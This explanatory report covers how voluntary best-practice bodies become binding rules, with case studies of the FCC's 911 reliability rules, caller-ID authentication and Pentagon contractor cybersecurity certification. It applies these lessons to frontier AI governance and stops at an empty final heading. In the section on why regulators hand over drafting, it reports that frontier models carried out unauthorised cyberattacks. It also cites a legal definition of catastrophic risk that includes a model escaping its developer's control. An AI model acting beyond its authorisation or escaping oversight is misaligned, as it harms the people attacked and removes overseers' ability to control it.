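# Bodies that write AI best practices before binding rules exist

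## How voluntary guidance becomes a rule

Governments often regulate a new technology in two stages. First, a working group of companies, outside experts and officials writes down recommended practices, which each company can choose whether to follow. A public authority may later make a version of them compulsory, sometimes after many years. Telephone networks and chemical plants have both gone through parts of this process, and in the 2020s governments in Europe, Britain, China and the United States began to try it on artificial intelligence. The hardest case is frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Nine bodies offer evidence on whether the process can produce sound practices for testing and securing these models. Two are from telecommunications and defence contracting, and seven are from AI.

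### Arrangements and texts

Some of the vocabulary describes who does the work, and some describes how much force the resulting text has.

Under self-regulation, companies write, apply and enforce their own rules, and no public body has an official role. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models while they run, participating AI companies set the standards, and only reputation, contracts and peer pressure hold them to those standards. The paper's examples include the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and the commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023.

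Under co-regulation, a private or mixed body writes the detailed rules and a public authority approves, adopts or enforces them. The EU officially defined co-regulation and self-regulation in the European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Interinstitutional agreement on better law-making* (2003), which a newer agreement replaced in 2016. Lawmakers who chose co-regulation set the objectives in a statute and entrusted the means of achieving them to "parties which are recognised in the field". The Commission then checked whether the parties' agreement complied with the law, and the statute could allow two months for Parliament or the Council to propose changes or object. Self-regulation involved far fewer procedures and generally did not commit the institutions to a position on the resulting text.

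A best practice is a recommended way of doing something that nobody has to follow unless a law, contract or regulator requires it. The telecommunications industry uses the term more strictly than most. According to the *NRSC Best Practice Tutorial* from ATIS, an American industry standards group, a practice should address a class of problems rather than a single incident, experts should have reached consensus on it, and companies should have proven it "through actual implementation". Many AI safety practices would have difficulty meeting that last condition, because developers have used them for only a few years and on models that they soon replaced.

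A technical standard is a specification that a recognised standards organisation adopts under its formal procedure. Like best practices, standards are voluntary under the European Union's standardisation regulation (2024), which defines a standard as a specification with which "compliance is not compulsory". A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards organisation writes at the Commission's request and that the EU then cites in its Official Journal. A public authority can enforce a binding rule, such as a statute or regulation, with penalties.

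Best practices and ordinary technical standards have the least legal force, though they differ in prestige. Harmonised standards have more, because EU law rewards companies that follow them, and binding rules have the most. Self-regulation normally produces texts with the least legal force, but co-regulation can give the same text more.

### Why regulators hand over the drafting

Governments usually rely on private actors for their knowledge. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, a study of European environmental policy, observe that politicians do this in technically complex fields because private actors know more. The knowledge gap is wide in frontier AI, since developers hold the models, the test results and the records of what went wrong.

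Lawmakers also draw on voluntary guidance because AI changes quickly. The 2003 EU agreement recommended co-regulation partly because a statute could then keep to essentials and leave the rest to people with experience. In AI, even the essentials change. In 2024 the public knew AI mainly as a research aid and image generator. By the end of 2026, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), frontier models were solving complex multistep problems on their own and had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. A statute that listed the necessary tests in 2024 would probably have listed the wrong ones. Practitioners also complain that official rules are too abstract to use. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research inside AI companies, concludes that staff are more likely to turn a requirement into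 lasting practice when it fits the way they already build and test systems.

When companies help write the rules, they may write ones that suit them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how the EU's AI Act relies on technical standards and codes of practice to turn broad duties into concrete ones. Industry helps shape both, and both leave companies considerable discretion over how they comply. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) explains why companies would want that discretion. A developer that slows down for safety bears the burden alone while everyone shares the benefit, and a precise commitment removes options that managers may want later.

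A standard can favor the firms that write it even when they act in good faith. *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer 2012) describes how European shipping containers came in many incompatible sizes until, in the mid-1990s, firms that moved freight between road and rail began to write a common standard. Their container was better than most in use and could also travel by canal and sea. It was also rather wide, which suited them, but canal and sea carriers would have preferred a narrower one.

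Drafting can be slow. In the same case, the committee reached a preliminary agreement on the basic dimensions in May 1997, but in 2003 the Commission was still only proposing to recognise them as official European standards.

The remaining danger is weak checking. Self-regulation, as *Beyond Training* defines it, has no accredited laboratories or independent auditors, yet some of the technical safeguards the paper examines depend on a trusted outsider of that kind. *Beyond Training* concedes that an industry consortium could set one up, but that would go beyond companies vouching for themselves.

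In 2003, the EU institutions ruled out both self-regulation and co-regulation where "fundamental rights or important political options are at stake". By that test, a government could reasonably ask engineers how to measure a model's skill at hacking, but it would be much harder to justify asking them how large a chance of disaster the public should accept. Setting a threshold in a safety policy tends to involve answering both questions.

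### How a text gains force

The weakest form of official backing is a recommendation. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Voluntary Adoption of Network Reliability* (2017) asked but did not require small and rural American telecommunications carriers to "review and consider implementing, where appropriate" the practices that the regulator's advisory council had recommended.

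A safe harbour gives a company legal protection for following an approved practice. A Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 contains one that refers to a voluntary risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes guidelines but does not regulate. Law firms describe its reach differently. DLA Piper (2025) presents substantial compliance with the NIST framework, or another recognised one, as a defence in its own right. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* gives a narrower reading, in which a company escapes liability only for violations that it discovers itself, and its own risk review counts only if the company substantially complies with such a framework. Either way, the Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of the NIST text, so NIST can change what the defence requires without a vote in Texas.

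The European counterpart is the presumption of conformity, under which a company that follows a harmonised standard is treated as meeting the legal duty the standard covers, unless somebody shows otherwise. Companies can comply in another way, but they then have to show that they meet the duty.

Governments can also make guidance mandatory through procurement conditions, which a supplier must meet to win or keep a government contract. American defence contractors became subject to security guidelines this way. Suppliers can avoid these conditions if they are willing to give up the government's business.

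An attestation is a company's own signed statement that it meets a requirement, and a certification is the same statement made by an outside assessor. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, lists the forms that outside assessment can take under world trade rules, including laboratory tests of a product and reviews of a manufacturer's quality management. Certification has little legal force of its own, but it matters in practice when buyers or regulators refuse to deal with a company that lacks it.

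Licences and filing duties are more binding. A company that needs a licence may not operate, or may not release a product, until a regulator agrees, and the regulator can make a best practice a condition of the licence. A filing duty is milder because the company only has to tell the authorities or the public what it does, without needing approval. California chose filing duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which requires a large developer of frontier models to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of the models.

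A practice becomes most binding when lawmakers copy it into a statute, as they did in the California act. In its findings, the legislature noted that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but complained that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. It therefore made the practice compulsory and required each large developer to comply with its own framework or face a civil penalty. The company still writes the framework that binds it. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", which the act does not list. A drafting body could supply them, although a developer has only to describe its approach, which may be thin.

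*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticized that looseness and argued that a federal law should let agencies turn best practices into formal standards and hold companies to them. Illinois has since gone further than California in a different way, by requiring annual audits by independent outsiders, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The audits start in 2028, according to *United States*, a survey of the emerging rules by the lawyer Jonathan Tam.

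When a voluntary code resembles a later law, it is not always clear which influenced the other. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, recount how the American chemical industry's trade association drew up a safety code, Responsible Care, around the time Congress was debating amendments to the Clean Air Act. The statute that followed had much in common with the code. It required firms to list their hazardous chemicals, work through possible accidents and write a prevention plan.

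Voluntary guidance can gain formal status in stages. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an article on EU technology policy, describes how this happened with the rules for online platforms. Platforms signed a code on hate speech in 2016 and another on disinformation in 2018. Critics said the 2018 code lacked enforcement, and a stronger version followed in 2022. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, then gave such codes a formal place in co-regulation.

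### The threat of legislation

Companies have more reason to draft guidance seriously when they expect the alternative to be a law that somebody else writes. Political scientists call this the shadow of hierarchy. Héritier and Eckert found that the threat of legislation made European industries willing to regulate themselves. Under that threat, a company that would otherwise let its rivals pay for safety can no longer assume that doing nothing is free. The expectation alone can be enough, since many of the studies in the 2026 review of AI companies indicate that firms change their behaviour before any rule is enforced.

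The container standard is a counter-example. When the Commission proposed recognising the new container in 2003, it implied that it would legislate if the industry did not adopt a single standard. Firms believed the threat, but the Commission would not explain what it had in mind, and rumours spread that governments would give the new containers tax advantages or force the old ones off the market. The standardisation work, which had been going fairly well, immediately began to fail. Meyer concludes that the threat opened a technical process to political dispute. It gave carriers who disliked the design, and had been free to ignore it, a reason to fight it.

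One industry's failure is compatible with the general finding. A threat to legislate on a subject gets companies to negotiate, but a threat to impose the specific text they are negotiating gives every company it disadvantages a reason to block it, especially if nobody knows what the penalty will be.

American AI companies now face a credible threat of binding rules, but the content of those rules is unclear. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027. AP reported in December 2026 that proposals included federal safety standards and continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, but that lawmakers had not agreed on the core of a bill. President Trump has encouraged companies to police themselves. Members of both parties support compulsory safety frameworks, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing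 of any law uncertain under divided government.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a bill that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, drafted and gave to members of Congress. Under the bill, outside evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and regularly review each large developer. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure and outside evaluation, which would help Anthropic because it would otherwise be subject to several states' rules.

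### Frontier models, evaluation and security

Each body defines frontier models differently. California counts a model as frontier if its developer used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it, including later fine-tuning. New York uses the same threshold but also requires a computing cost above $100 million, and it covers smaller models that developers train on the output of larger ones, according to the National Law Review. The framework behind Anthropic's bill would cover developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

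An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Regulators are most concerned with tests for dangerous abilities, such as those in California's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and escape from its developer's control, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published thresholds at which evaluation results call for stronger safeguards, and have promised to hold a model back if those safeguards are missing. Mengesha points out that these promises have a weakness, because Anthropic has said it may lower its safeguards if a rival passes the same threshold without them. No company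 can fix this by itself, which is an argument for a common text.

Security practices protect the model from theft and misuse. Thieves want the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs, because whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's controls. Customers misuse a model when they ask it for help with an attack, and developers respond by training models to refuse and by monitoring use. An evaluator tests the model, while an external auditor is an outside organisation that checks whether the company follows its safety policy.

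### Six questions

Six questions make the nine cases comparable.

1. Who wrote the text? The road and rail firms got a container that suited them, and membership of a drafting group is often the best clue to its contents.
2. Who paid? Drafting takes months of expert time, and companies can usually spare more of it than universities or campaign groups.
3. What made companies follow it? The answer may be any rung of the ladder, or only the fear of a higher one.
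4. Who checked? A company's own word, an outside assessor and a government inspector are very different kinds of evidence.
5. What did the regulator do with it? It may have endorsed the text, rewritten it, made it compulsory or let it lapse.
6. Did conduct change? Companies can sign a text that describes what they already do, so a long list of signatories settles little.

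## Telephone network best practices and the American 911 rules

Since 1992, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone, cable and broadcast networks, has asked advisory councils to write best practices for telephone companies. Companies could ignore these practices without penalty for two decades. In June 2012, a storm left more than two million people unable to reach 911, the emergency number. About eighteen months later, the FCC made some of the practices compulsory.

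### How the council works

The Communications Security, Reliability, and Interoperability Council (CSRIC) replaced an older council in 2007. It can only make recommendations. Each council sits for two years under a charter, and the FCC's chairman appoints its members. In May 2026 the FCC (2026) named the tenth council. Its two co-chairs came from the equipment maker Ericsson and the Department of Justice. About two thirds of the 54 other members came from companies and trade associations, including AT&T, Verizon, Google and Apple. Most of the rest came from government agencies, 911 organisations and groups for deaf or disabled people.

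Members serve unpaid. The FCC bars registered lobbyists from serving as individual experts, but not from representing a company or an association.

Working groups draft the recommendations and can bring in specialists from outside the council. The tenth council has six working groups, whose subjects include undersea cables, ransomware and "sunny day" outages, which happen without a storm. Each group reports to the full council, which meets in public and decides whether to adopt the recommendations. The FCC can then encourage companies to follow the adopted practices, as it did with small and rural carriers in 2017. The collection eventually contained several thousand practices, and in 2011 CSRIC ranked them by importance so that companies would know where to start.

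According to the FCC's *Improving 911 Reliability* (2013), the order that later made some of the best practices compulsory, the practices generally covered what companies said they were already doing consistently, because the council worked by consensus. The FCC relied on outage reports rather than network inspections to check this. Companies must file these reports when a failure is large enough, for example when it lasts at least 30 minutes and could affect 900,000 user-minutes (users multiplied by minutes lost). So the FCC usually found out that a company had skipped a practice only after the network had failed.

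In March 2010 the FCC's public safety bureau reminded companies of the 911 practices, because outage reports had shown many outages that they could have avoided cheaply by sending calls over separate routes. It issued another reminder on 6 June 2012, 23 days before the storm. The FCC's archived web page *Communications Security, Reliability, and Interoperability Council III* lists a new council report on 911 practices under the same date.

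### The storm of June 2012

On 29 June 2012, a derecho, a fast, long-lived windstorm that arrives with little warning, crossed the Midwest and the mid-Atlantic states and killed 22 people. According to the FCC's *Impact of the June 2012 Derecho on Communications Networks and Services* (2013), 77 emergency call centres serving more than 3.6 million people in six states lost some of their connections, including those that carried data on callers' locations. Seventeen of them, in three states, lost service completely, affecting more than two million people. The centre in Fairfax County, Virginia, just outside Washington, was cut off for seven hours and missed about 1,900 calls.

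The worst failures began in two Verizon buildings that housed telephone switches, in Arlington and Fairfax. When the mains power went out, one backup generator in each building failed to start, and some of the batteries ran down within three to five hours. Virginia's state regulator found that the Arlington generator had also failed a routine test two days earlier, although Verizon had told officials that it passed. The equipment that monitored the Arlington building had only 30 minutes of battery power, and when that ran out Verizon could no longer monitor 34 sites remotely. The Fairfax alarm was wrongly labelled "major", and staff were handling only "critical" alarms that night, so nobody sent a technician until the batteries were flat.

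Frontier, the main 911 carrier in West Virginia, had a similar problem. It had disconnected a spare monitoring circuit a few days before the storm and had not reconnected it, apparently because of a misunderstanding between staff. The storm then knocked out the remaining circuit.

CSRIC had already written practices on most of this. Companies were supposed to run their generators regularly, for example for an hour each month, and install each one so that it did not depend on another. They were also to check from time to time that circuits meant to be separate followed separate routes. The FCC reviewed more than 500 outage reports, interviewed 28 call centres and eight communications companies, and concluded in January 2013 that companies would have avoided most of the 911 failures if they had followed the practices.

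That was a regulator's judgement in hindsight, but the inquiry also allowed a rough comparison between companies. In 2011 the industry standards group ATIS had published advice on a fault in which equipment wrongly treats working lines as broken and shuts them down when a call centre suddenly receives many calls. During the storm, companies that had adopted all of the advice did better than two that had adopted only some or none of it. Those two companies' lines shut down at three call centres in three states. One of the two, CenturyLink, had been on the team that wrote the advice. It had adopted the recommendation on monitoring but declined to change a router setting because it thought the change could cause other faults. Three call centres are a small sample, but CenturyLink's case shows that a company that helps write a practice may still not follow all of it.

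### The certification rule

The FCC proposed four possible responses in March 2013: regular reports, yearly certification, binding design standards, or inspections. Most of the large carriers wanted to keep the voluntary system. AT&T argued that competition already pushed companies to invest in reliability. The FCC replied that a call centre usually has few suppliers to choose from and cannot realistically switch. On 12 December 2013 it voted three to two for certification.

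The rule requires companies that route 911 calls to take reasonable measures in three areas:

- **Circuit diversity.** Calls should travel over physically separate lines, so that one break cannot cut off a call centre. Companies must check and label these lines every year.
- **Backup power.** Buildings that serve call centres directly need enough backup power to keep working, and companies must test and maintain it.
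- **Network monitoring.** The links that tell engineers what is happening in the network should also follow separate routes.

Each year a corporate officer with budget authority over the whole 911 network must sign a statement under penalty of perjury. The FCC calls this a certification, but it is an attestation in the ordinary sense because, unlike some defence contractors, the companies do not need an outside assessor. AT&T wanted to let less senior managers sign, but the FCC refused, reasoning that they could not authorise spending on repairs.

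A company counts as compliant in an area if it carries out all the practices listed for that area. It does not have to submit evidence, but it must keep its records for two years. A company can instead certify that it has taken alternative measures, but it must then explain why they are reasonable for each site. FCC staff review these explanations and can order changes. This arrangement resembles Europe's presumption of conformity.

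The FCC had to make the council's wording more specific. CSRIC had advised companies to audit their circuits "periodically", and in practice they did so every two or three years. Fairfax County pointed out that the advice did not define an acceptable audit. The FCC made the audit yearly and specified what it had to cover. A regulator may be unable to enforce wording that is vague enough for every company on a council to accept.

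### Why advice became a duty in 2013

After Hurricane Katrina, the FCC adopted minimum requirements for backup power in 2007, but wireless companies challenged them in court and they never took effect. The FCC also ordered companies to report on the resilience of their 911 networks, but the reports were too general to be of much use.

In 2013 the FCC was in a stronger position. The failure had happened in the Washington suburbs, and an association of rural carriers complained that the slow recovery "took place in full view" of federal officials. The FCC also had a text to work from. When CenturyLink and Verizon suggested that a group of experts first choose a core set of practices, the FCC answered that CSRIC was such a group and had already done so. The companies' own engineers had helped write the practices, so the companies could not easily call them unreasonable.

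The FCC also had legal power. The Communications Act makes it responsible for promoting "safety of life and property" through communications, and other statutes give it duties on 911. Ajit Pai, one of the two dissenting commissioners, read those duties more narrowly, arguing that Congress had asked the FCC to work with industry and public safety bodies on best practices and had left 911 contracts and funding to others.

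Pai accepted that the voluntary system had failed. Companies had claimed to follow the practices, but never formally to the FCC, so the agency could do little when the claim turned out to be false. He would have supported a formal statement from each company on whether it followed the practices, along with a single audit of all important 911 circuits. But he objected to the general duty to take "reasonable measures" and to the power it gave FCC staff to order a company to redesign its network.

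The two sides also disagreed about cost. The majority estimated that the whole rule would cost companies about $9 million a year, while Pai estimated that the yearly audits alone would cost between $9 million and $22.4 million. The majority also estimated that the rule would save at least one life a year, which the Department of Transportation valued at $9.1 million. The majority based this estimate on a Pennsylvania study that linked better information on callers' locations to fewer deaths from heart emergencies. AT&T objected that the study was about location data and did not measure the harm from outages. The majority replied that its figure was a minimum, since it left out all the other reasons people call 911. That is a fair point, but it means the case for the rule depended mostly on benefits that nobody had measured.

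ATIS warned that turning best practices into rules would disrupt the work of writing them. This is a serious worry for any drafting body, because companies may hold back if they expect a regulator to enforce what they recommend. In this case the work continued, and in 2019 CSRIC recommended practices for the newer 911 networks that run on internet technology. The FCC drew on those recommendations when it rewrote its rules in 2026.

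### What happened to 911 reliability

It is hard to tell how much the 2013 rule helped, because the FCC did not compare outage rates before and after 2013 for the companies the rule covered. The FCC's *Facilitating Implementation of Next Generation 911 Services (NG911)* (2026) reports that large multistate outages became more common in the decade after the rule, as call centres moved to internet technology. Many began with companies the rule did not cover, such as firms that gather 911 calls from several carriers and transport them over long distances. New York's regulator said these outages took much longer to identify and understand. Further outages occurred in six states between mid-2025 and early 2026, some caused by a single cut cable.

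In June 2026 the FCC extended the duty to the newer companies. An FCC compliance guide (2026) describes the covered services as those whose failure would impede the routing, delivery or transfer of 911 calls in real time. After an 18-month transition, companies will replace the yearly certification with a single filing, which they will update only when something important changes. State and local 911 authorities, which are the companies' customers, will be able to check the companies' claims by reading the filings, subject to confidentiality rules. However, an officer will no longer have to review the network and sign for it every year.

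### Caller-ID authentication

Industry engineers also wrote the rules against faked caller ID, and in this case Congress intervened. Fraudsters often fake the number shown on the recipient's phone so that the call seems to come from someone familiar. According to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, designed STIR, a way to sign calls digitally, to counter this. ATIS and another industry group, the SIP Forum, then wrote SHAKEN, which sets out how telephone companies should use STIR.

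When somebody makes a call, their telephone company adds a digital signature and a grade of A, B or C. The grade reflects how well the company knows the customer and whether it believes the customer has the right to use the number. The receiving company checks the signature and can consider it when deciding whether to block the call or label it as suspicious. An A grade does not mean that the call is honest, since a fraudster can have the right to use a number. The system works only on networks that use internet technology.

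In 2018 the industry set up its own authority, STI-GA, to decide which companies could sign calls. STI-GA (2026) says the system was left in industry hands partly because industry could react quickly. In 2019 Congress passed the TRACED Act, which required companies to introduce caller-ID authentication. The FCC then made three ATIS standards, as they stood on 31 March 2020, the legal minimum. Because the FCC fixed the date, ATIS could not change a company's legal duties by editing a document, whereas NIST can under the Texas AI law.

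Adoption has been uneven. The consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund found that 4,084 of the 9,242 telephone companies that had filed with the FCC by September 2025 had fully installed the software, The Independent reported. That was 44 per cent, down from 47 per cent a year earlier. The count gives a tiny company the same weight as AT&T. TNS (2026), a firm that analyses call traffic, measured by volume of calls instead and found that the seven biggest carriers signed about 85 per cent of the traffic between carriers, while the figure for smaller companies was about 20 per cent.

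The effect on illegal calls is less clear. INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), two trade associations, told the FCC that illegal automated calls remained "persistently high" even though companies had widely adopted the system. By contrast, In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* gives a total of 906,622 informal complaints to the FCC from 2020 to 2024 and calls this a significant decrease. But people may have stopped reporting the calls, and U.S. PIRG found that unwanted calls were rising again in 2025. None of these figures separates the effect of signing calls from that of other measures, such as call blocking.

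In its first review of the system, in 2022, the FCC applied a narrower test, which was how well the technology authenticated caller ID. According to the FCC (2024), the review found the system effective as designed, but its benefits depended on companies applying the standards properly. By May 2026, after roughly five years of use, the FCC was proposing stricter conditions for awarding each grade, fewer exemptions, and tougher checks on companies that pass on illegal calls. Congress had made the engineers' standards compulsory, but the system still relied on companies to award the grades honestly.

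### The council and AI

CSRIC has dealt with AI mainly as a tool for running telephone networks. The ninth council set up three working groups in 2024, including one on AI and machine learning, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. ExecutiveGov reported that the council was to explore how these technologies could make networks more reliable and secure. None of the tenth council's six groups is about AI, and neither council was asked to decide how to test AI models.

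The 911 case is still useful to anyone designing such a body, especially because of the outage reports. Without them, the FCC would have had little evidence that companies were neglecting practices they claimed to follow. California's requirement to report critical safety incidents could provide similar evidence about AI developers. But a regulator that wanted to turn developers' advice into rules would have much less to copy than the FCC did. Telephone companies had decades of experience, and an engineer can test a generator by switching it on, while AI developers have no equally settled way to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

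## Security guidelines for American defence contractors

The FCC made telephone practices compulsory through regulation. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, used contracts instead, requiring its suppliers to follow a NIST guideline on computer security. For years it relied on suppliers' own word that they complied. It then built a system of outside assessment, but suspended it in July 2026, four months before the main phase was due to start.

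### From guideline to contract clause

The Pentagon buys from about 200,000 companies, and many of them hold documents that are sensitive but not secret, such as engineering drawings. The government calls this controlled unclassified information. Foreign hackers want it, and a small machine shop's network is usually easier to break into than the Pentagon's.

In 2015 NIST published Special Publication 800-171, a list of security requirements for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. They cover matters such as who can log in, what records the system keeps, and how the company responds to a break-in. The list had no legal force of its own. According to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the office that audits federal programmes for Congress, the Pentagon has required suppliers that handle this information to meet 110 security requirements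 since 2016.

Clause 252.204-7012 in defence contracts creates the duty. According to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026), it requires "adequate security", which generally means following SP 800-171, and obliges contractors to impose the same terms on certain subcontractors. Contractors must also report cyber incidents within 72 hours. These reports resemble the outage reports that showed the FCC which telephone companies had neglected their practices, but they are weaker evidence because, unlike a dead phone line, the copying of a company's files may never be noticed.

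Unlike the telephone practices, this text came from a public agency. Companies had more influence over the later question of who would check.

### What self-reporting missed

According to GAO, the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2019 that suppliers were not consistently meeting the requirements. Suppliers had accepted the clause, but contracting officials had no routine way to check whether they had complied with it.

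Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes the Department of Justice's allegations against two related aerospace firms, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. The department said the firms billed the government between January 2018 and October 2024 while knowing that they had not met the security terms of their contracts. They allegedly had no written security plan for their systems for much of that time, submitted inaccurate assessments, and stored engineering documents with a cloud provider without making sure that the provider met the required standard. The firms settled in November 2026 for $13 million. The government did not allege that anyone had hacked them.

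Contractors can also misjudge their own security without lying. They assess their own systems and file a score in a Pentagon database. MeriTalk's *Report Finds Defense Contractors Unprepared for CMMC Compliance* (2026) describes a July 2026 survey of 273 contractors by the software company Kiteworks. In the survey, 96 per cent were confident that their score would survive a review, but only 60 per cent said they had a current score on file. At least a third were therefore confident about a score that was out of date or missing. Kiteworks sells compliance tools and benefits when contractors look unprepared, although these figures come from the contractors' own answers.

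### The certification programme

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020, Congress told the Pentagon to create a consistent security framework for its suppliers. The resulting Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) added a way to check that suppliers met existing requirements, and set new requirements for the most sensitive information.

The first version, from 2020, had five levels and relied heavily on outside assessors. Small businesses, which make up about three quarters of the suppliers, objected to the cost. HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) reports that the Pentagon reviewed the programme in 2021, cut it to three levels and let many more companies assess themselves. Writing the regulations took most of the next four years. The draft of the rule that put the programme into contracts drew comments from 97 respondents.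 The final rule appeared in the Federal Register (2025) in September 2025 and took effect on 10 November.

| Level | Information the company handles | Security requirements | Who assesses, and how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company or, for defence-related information, a private assessor, every three years |
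| 3 | Critical controlled information | The same 110 and 24 more | The Pentagon's own assessors, every three years |

At every level the company must also affirm each year that it still complies. Despite the programme's name, Level 1 and the self-assessed part of Level 2 require only the company's own attestation.

To pass at Level 2, a company must identify which of its systems hold the sensitive information, write a security plan for them, and show that it meets the 110 requirements. It can receive a conditional pass with some requirements unmet, but must meet them within 180 days. Officials choose the level for each contract, and a bidder must reach it by the time the Pentagon awards the contract.

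The Cyber AB, a non-governmental body, accredits the private assessors under a no-cost contract with the Pentagon. An assessment firm must pass a Level 2 assessment by Pentagon staff before it can assess others. The contractors it assesses pay its fees, which gives it a reason to be lenient, like an accountant paid by the company it audits. The Cyber AB's code of conduct is meant to limit this, and Elevate Consult's *CMMC Town Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors* (2026) mentions limits on the practice assessments that these firms may sell.

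CMMC has also fallen behind NIST, which issued a third revision of SP 800-171 in May 2024. The programme still uses the second, from 2020. Officials of the accreditation body told GAO that they could need up to a year to rewrite training and exams once new rules were final. The FCC accepted a similar delay when it froze its caller-ID standards as of a given date. A delay of several years may be tolerable for passwords and access logs, but would be much harder to accept for tests of AI models, because developers replace the models within months.

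### Certificates and costs

The Pentagon planned to introduce the programme in four phases over three years. The first, from November 2025, required only self-assessments. The second, due on 10 November 2026, would have brought in private assessors for Level 2.

There were never enough assessors. The accreditation body had authorised 92 assessment firms by December 2025, according to GAO. Companies had passed 89 outside assessments by April 2025 and 269 by July, according to ISI's *Cyber AB Monthly Data* (2025). Elevate Consult reports 896 final and 36 conditional certificates by February 2026, with 110 assessments in progress. A vendor's press release on Business Wire, citing the accreditation body, said 118,000 companies would need a certificate. On those figures, fewer than 1 per cent had one in February.

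Since a certificate lasts three years, keeping 118,000 companies certified would take about 39,000 assessments a year, or roughly 430 for each assessment firm. The phases would have spread out the demand at first, but assessment capacity would still have needed to grow greatly. GAO warned in March 2026 that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage. Pentagon officials told GAO that this was outside their control and that they could waive the requirement if necessary. GAO replied that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the programme.

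Estimates of the cost differ widely, partly because they measure different things. In 2021 the Pentagon estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. The Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency that represents small firms within government, estimated about $593,800 per small firm. Law firms disagree about what that figure covers. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) describes it as the cost of outside certification, while Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) calls it the cost of compliance. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, on a congressional hearing in November 2026, reports that Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company called SmartCert, received a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessor's fee and any repairs needed to pass.

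Spending on preparation and repairs mostly goes toward meeting requirements that the contract clause already imposed. A company that had been complying all along would pay for little beyond the assessment and the paperwork. The high estimates therefore suggest that many suppliers had not done what they had promised, which is awkward for the companies that cite them.

### Why a company would comply

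A simple calculation helps to explain why it matters who does the checking. *The figures in this example are invented for illustration.*

Suppose a machine shop makes a profit of $500,000 a year on defence contracts, and following the guideline would cost it $150,000 a year. If the shop cares only about money, it will follow the guideline when the cost is below the profit it would otherwise expect to lose:

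cost of the practice < chance of losing the contracts × profit from the contracts

If an outside assessor always finds the gaps, the shop is certain to lose the contracts unless it complies. Not complying would save $150,000 but lose $500,000, so the shop complies.

If the shop only has to sign its own statement, and the government catches one false statement in twenty each year, the expected loss falls to 5 per cent of $500,000, or $25,000. Signing falsely then leaves the shop $125,000 a year better off. The government would have to catch more than 30 per cent of false statements each year for a false signature to leave it worse off.

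Fines can make up for weak detection, but they have to be large. If the shop had a 5 per cent chance of being caught, the fine would need to exceed $2.5 million, five times its yearly profit from the contracts. If the chance were 1 per cent, the fine would need to exceed $14.5 million, and a shop of this size would go bankrupt long before it paid that. The ILC settlement shows that the government can obtain large sums, but it did so only after seven years of claims.

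Strict outside assessment also removes some suppliers that the Pentagon may want to keep. For example, a smaller shop whose defence contracts bring in only $120,000 a year cannot comply at a profit. If it is honest, it stops selling to the Pentagon under either system, but if it is dishonest, it stays under self-attestation and leaves only when an assessor arrives. The Pentagon will notice these departures much sooner than any improvement in security.

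Real companies have other motives, including pride in their work, fear of being hacked and the demands of other customers. A survey by the assessment company Redspin in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of how much these matter. According to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026), 78 per cent of respondents already had certification or were still working towards it, although the Pentagon had stopped asking for it. Redspin sells assessments, so its respondents were probably more interested in certification than most companies. Only 23 per cent of prime contractors, the large firms that deal directly with the Pentagon, said they were relaxing their demands on subcontractors, and 40 per cent had not decided. These firms could keep requiring certification for a while even if the government did not.

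### The suspension

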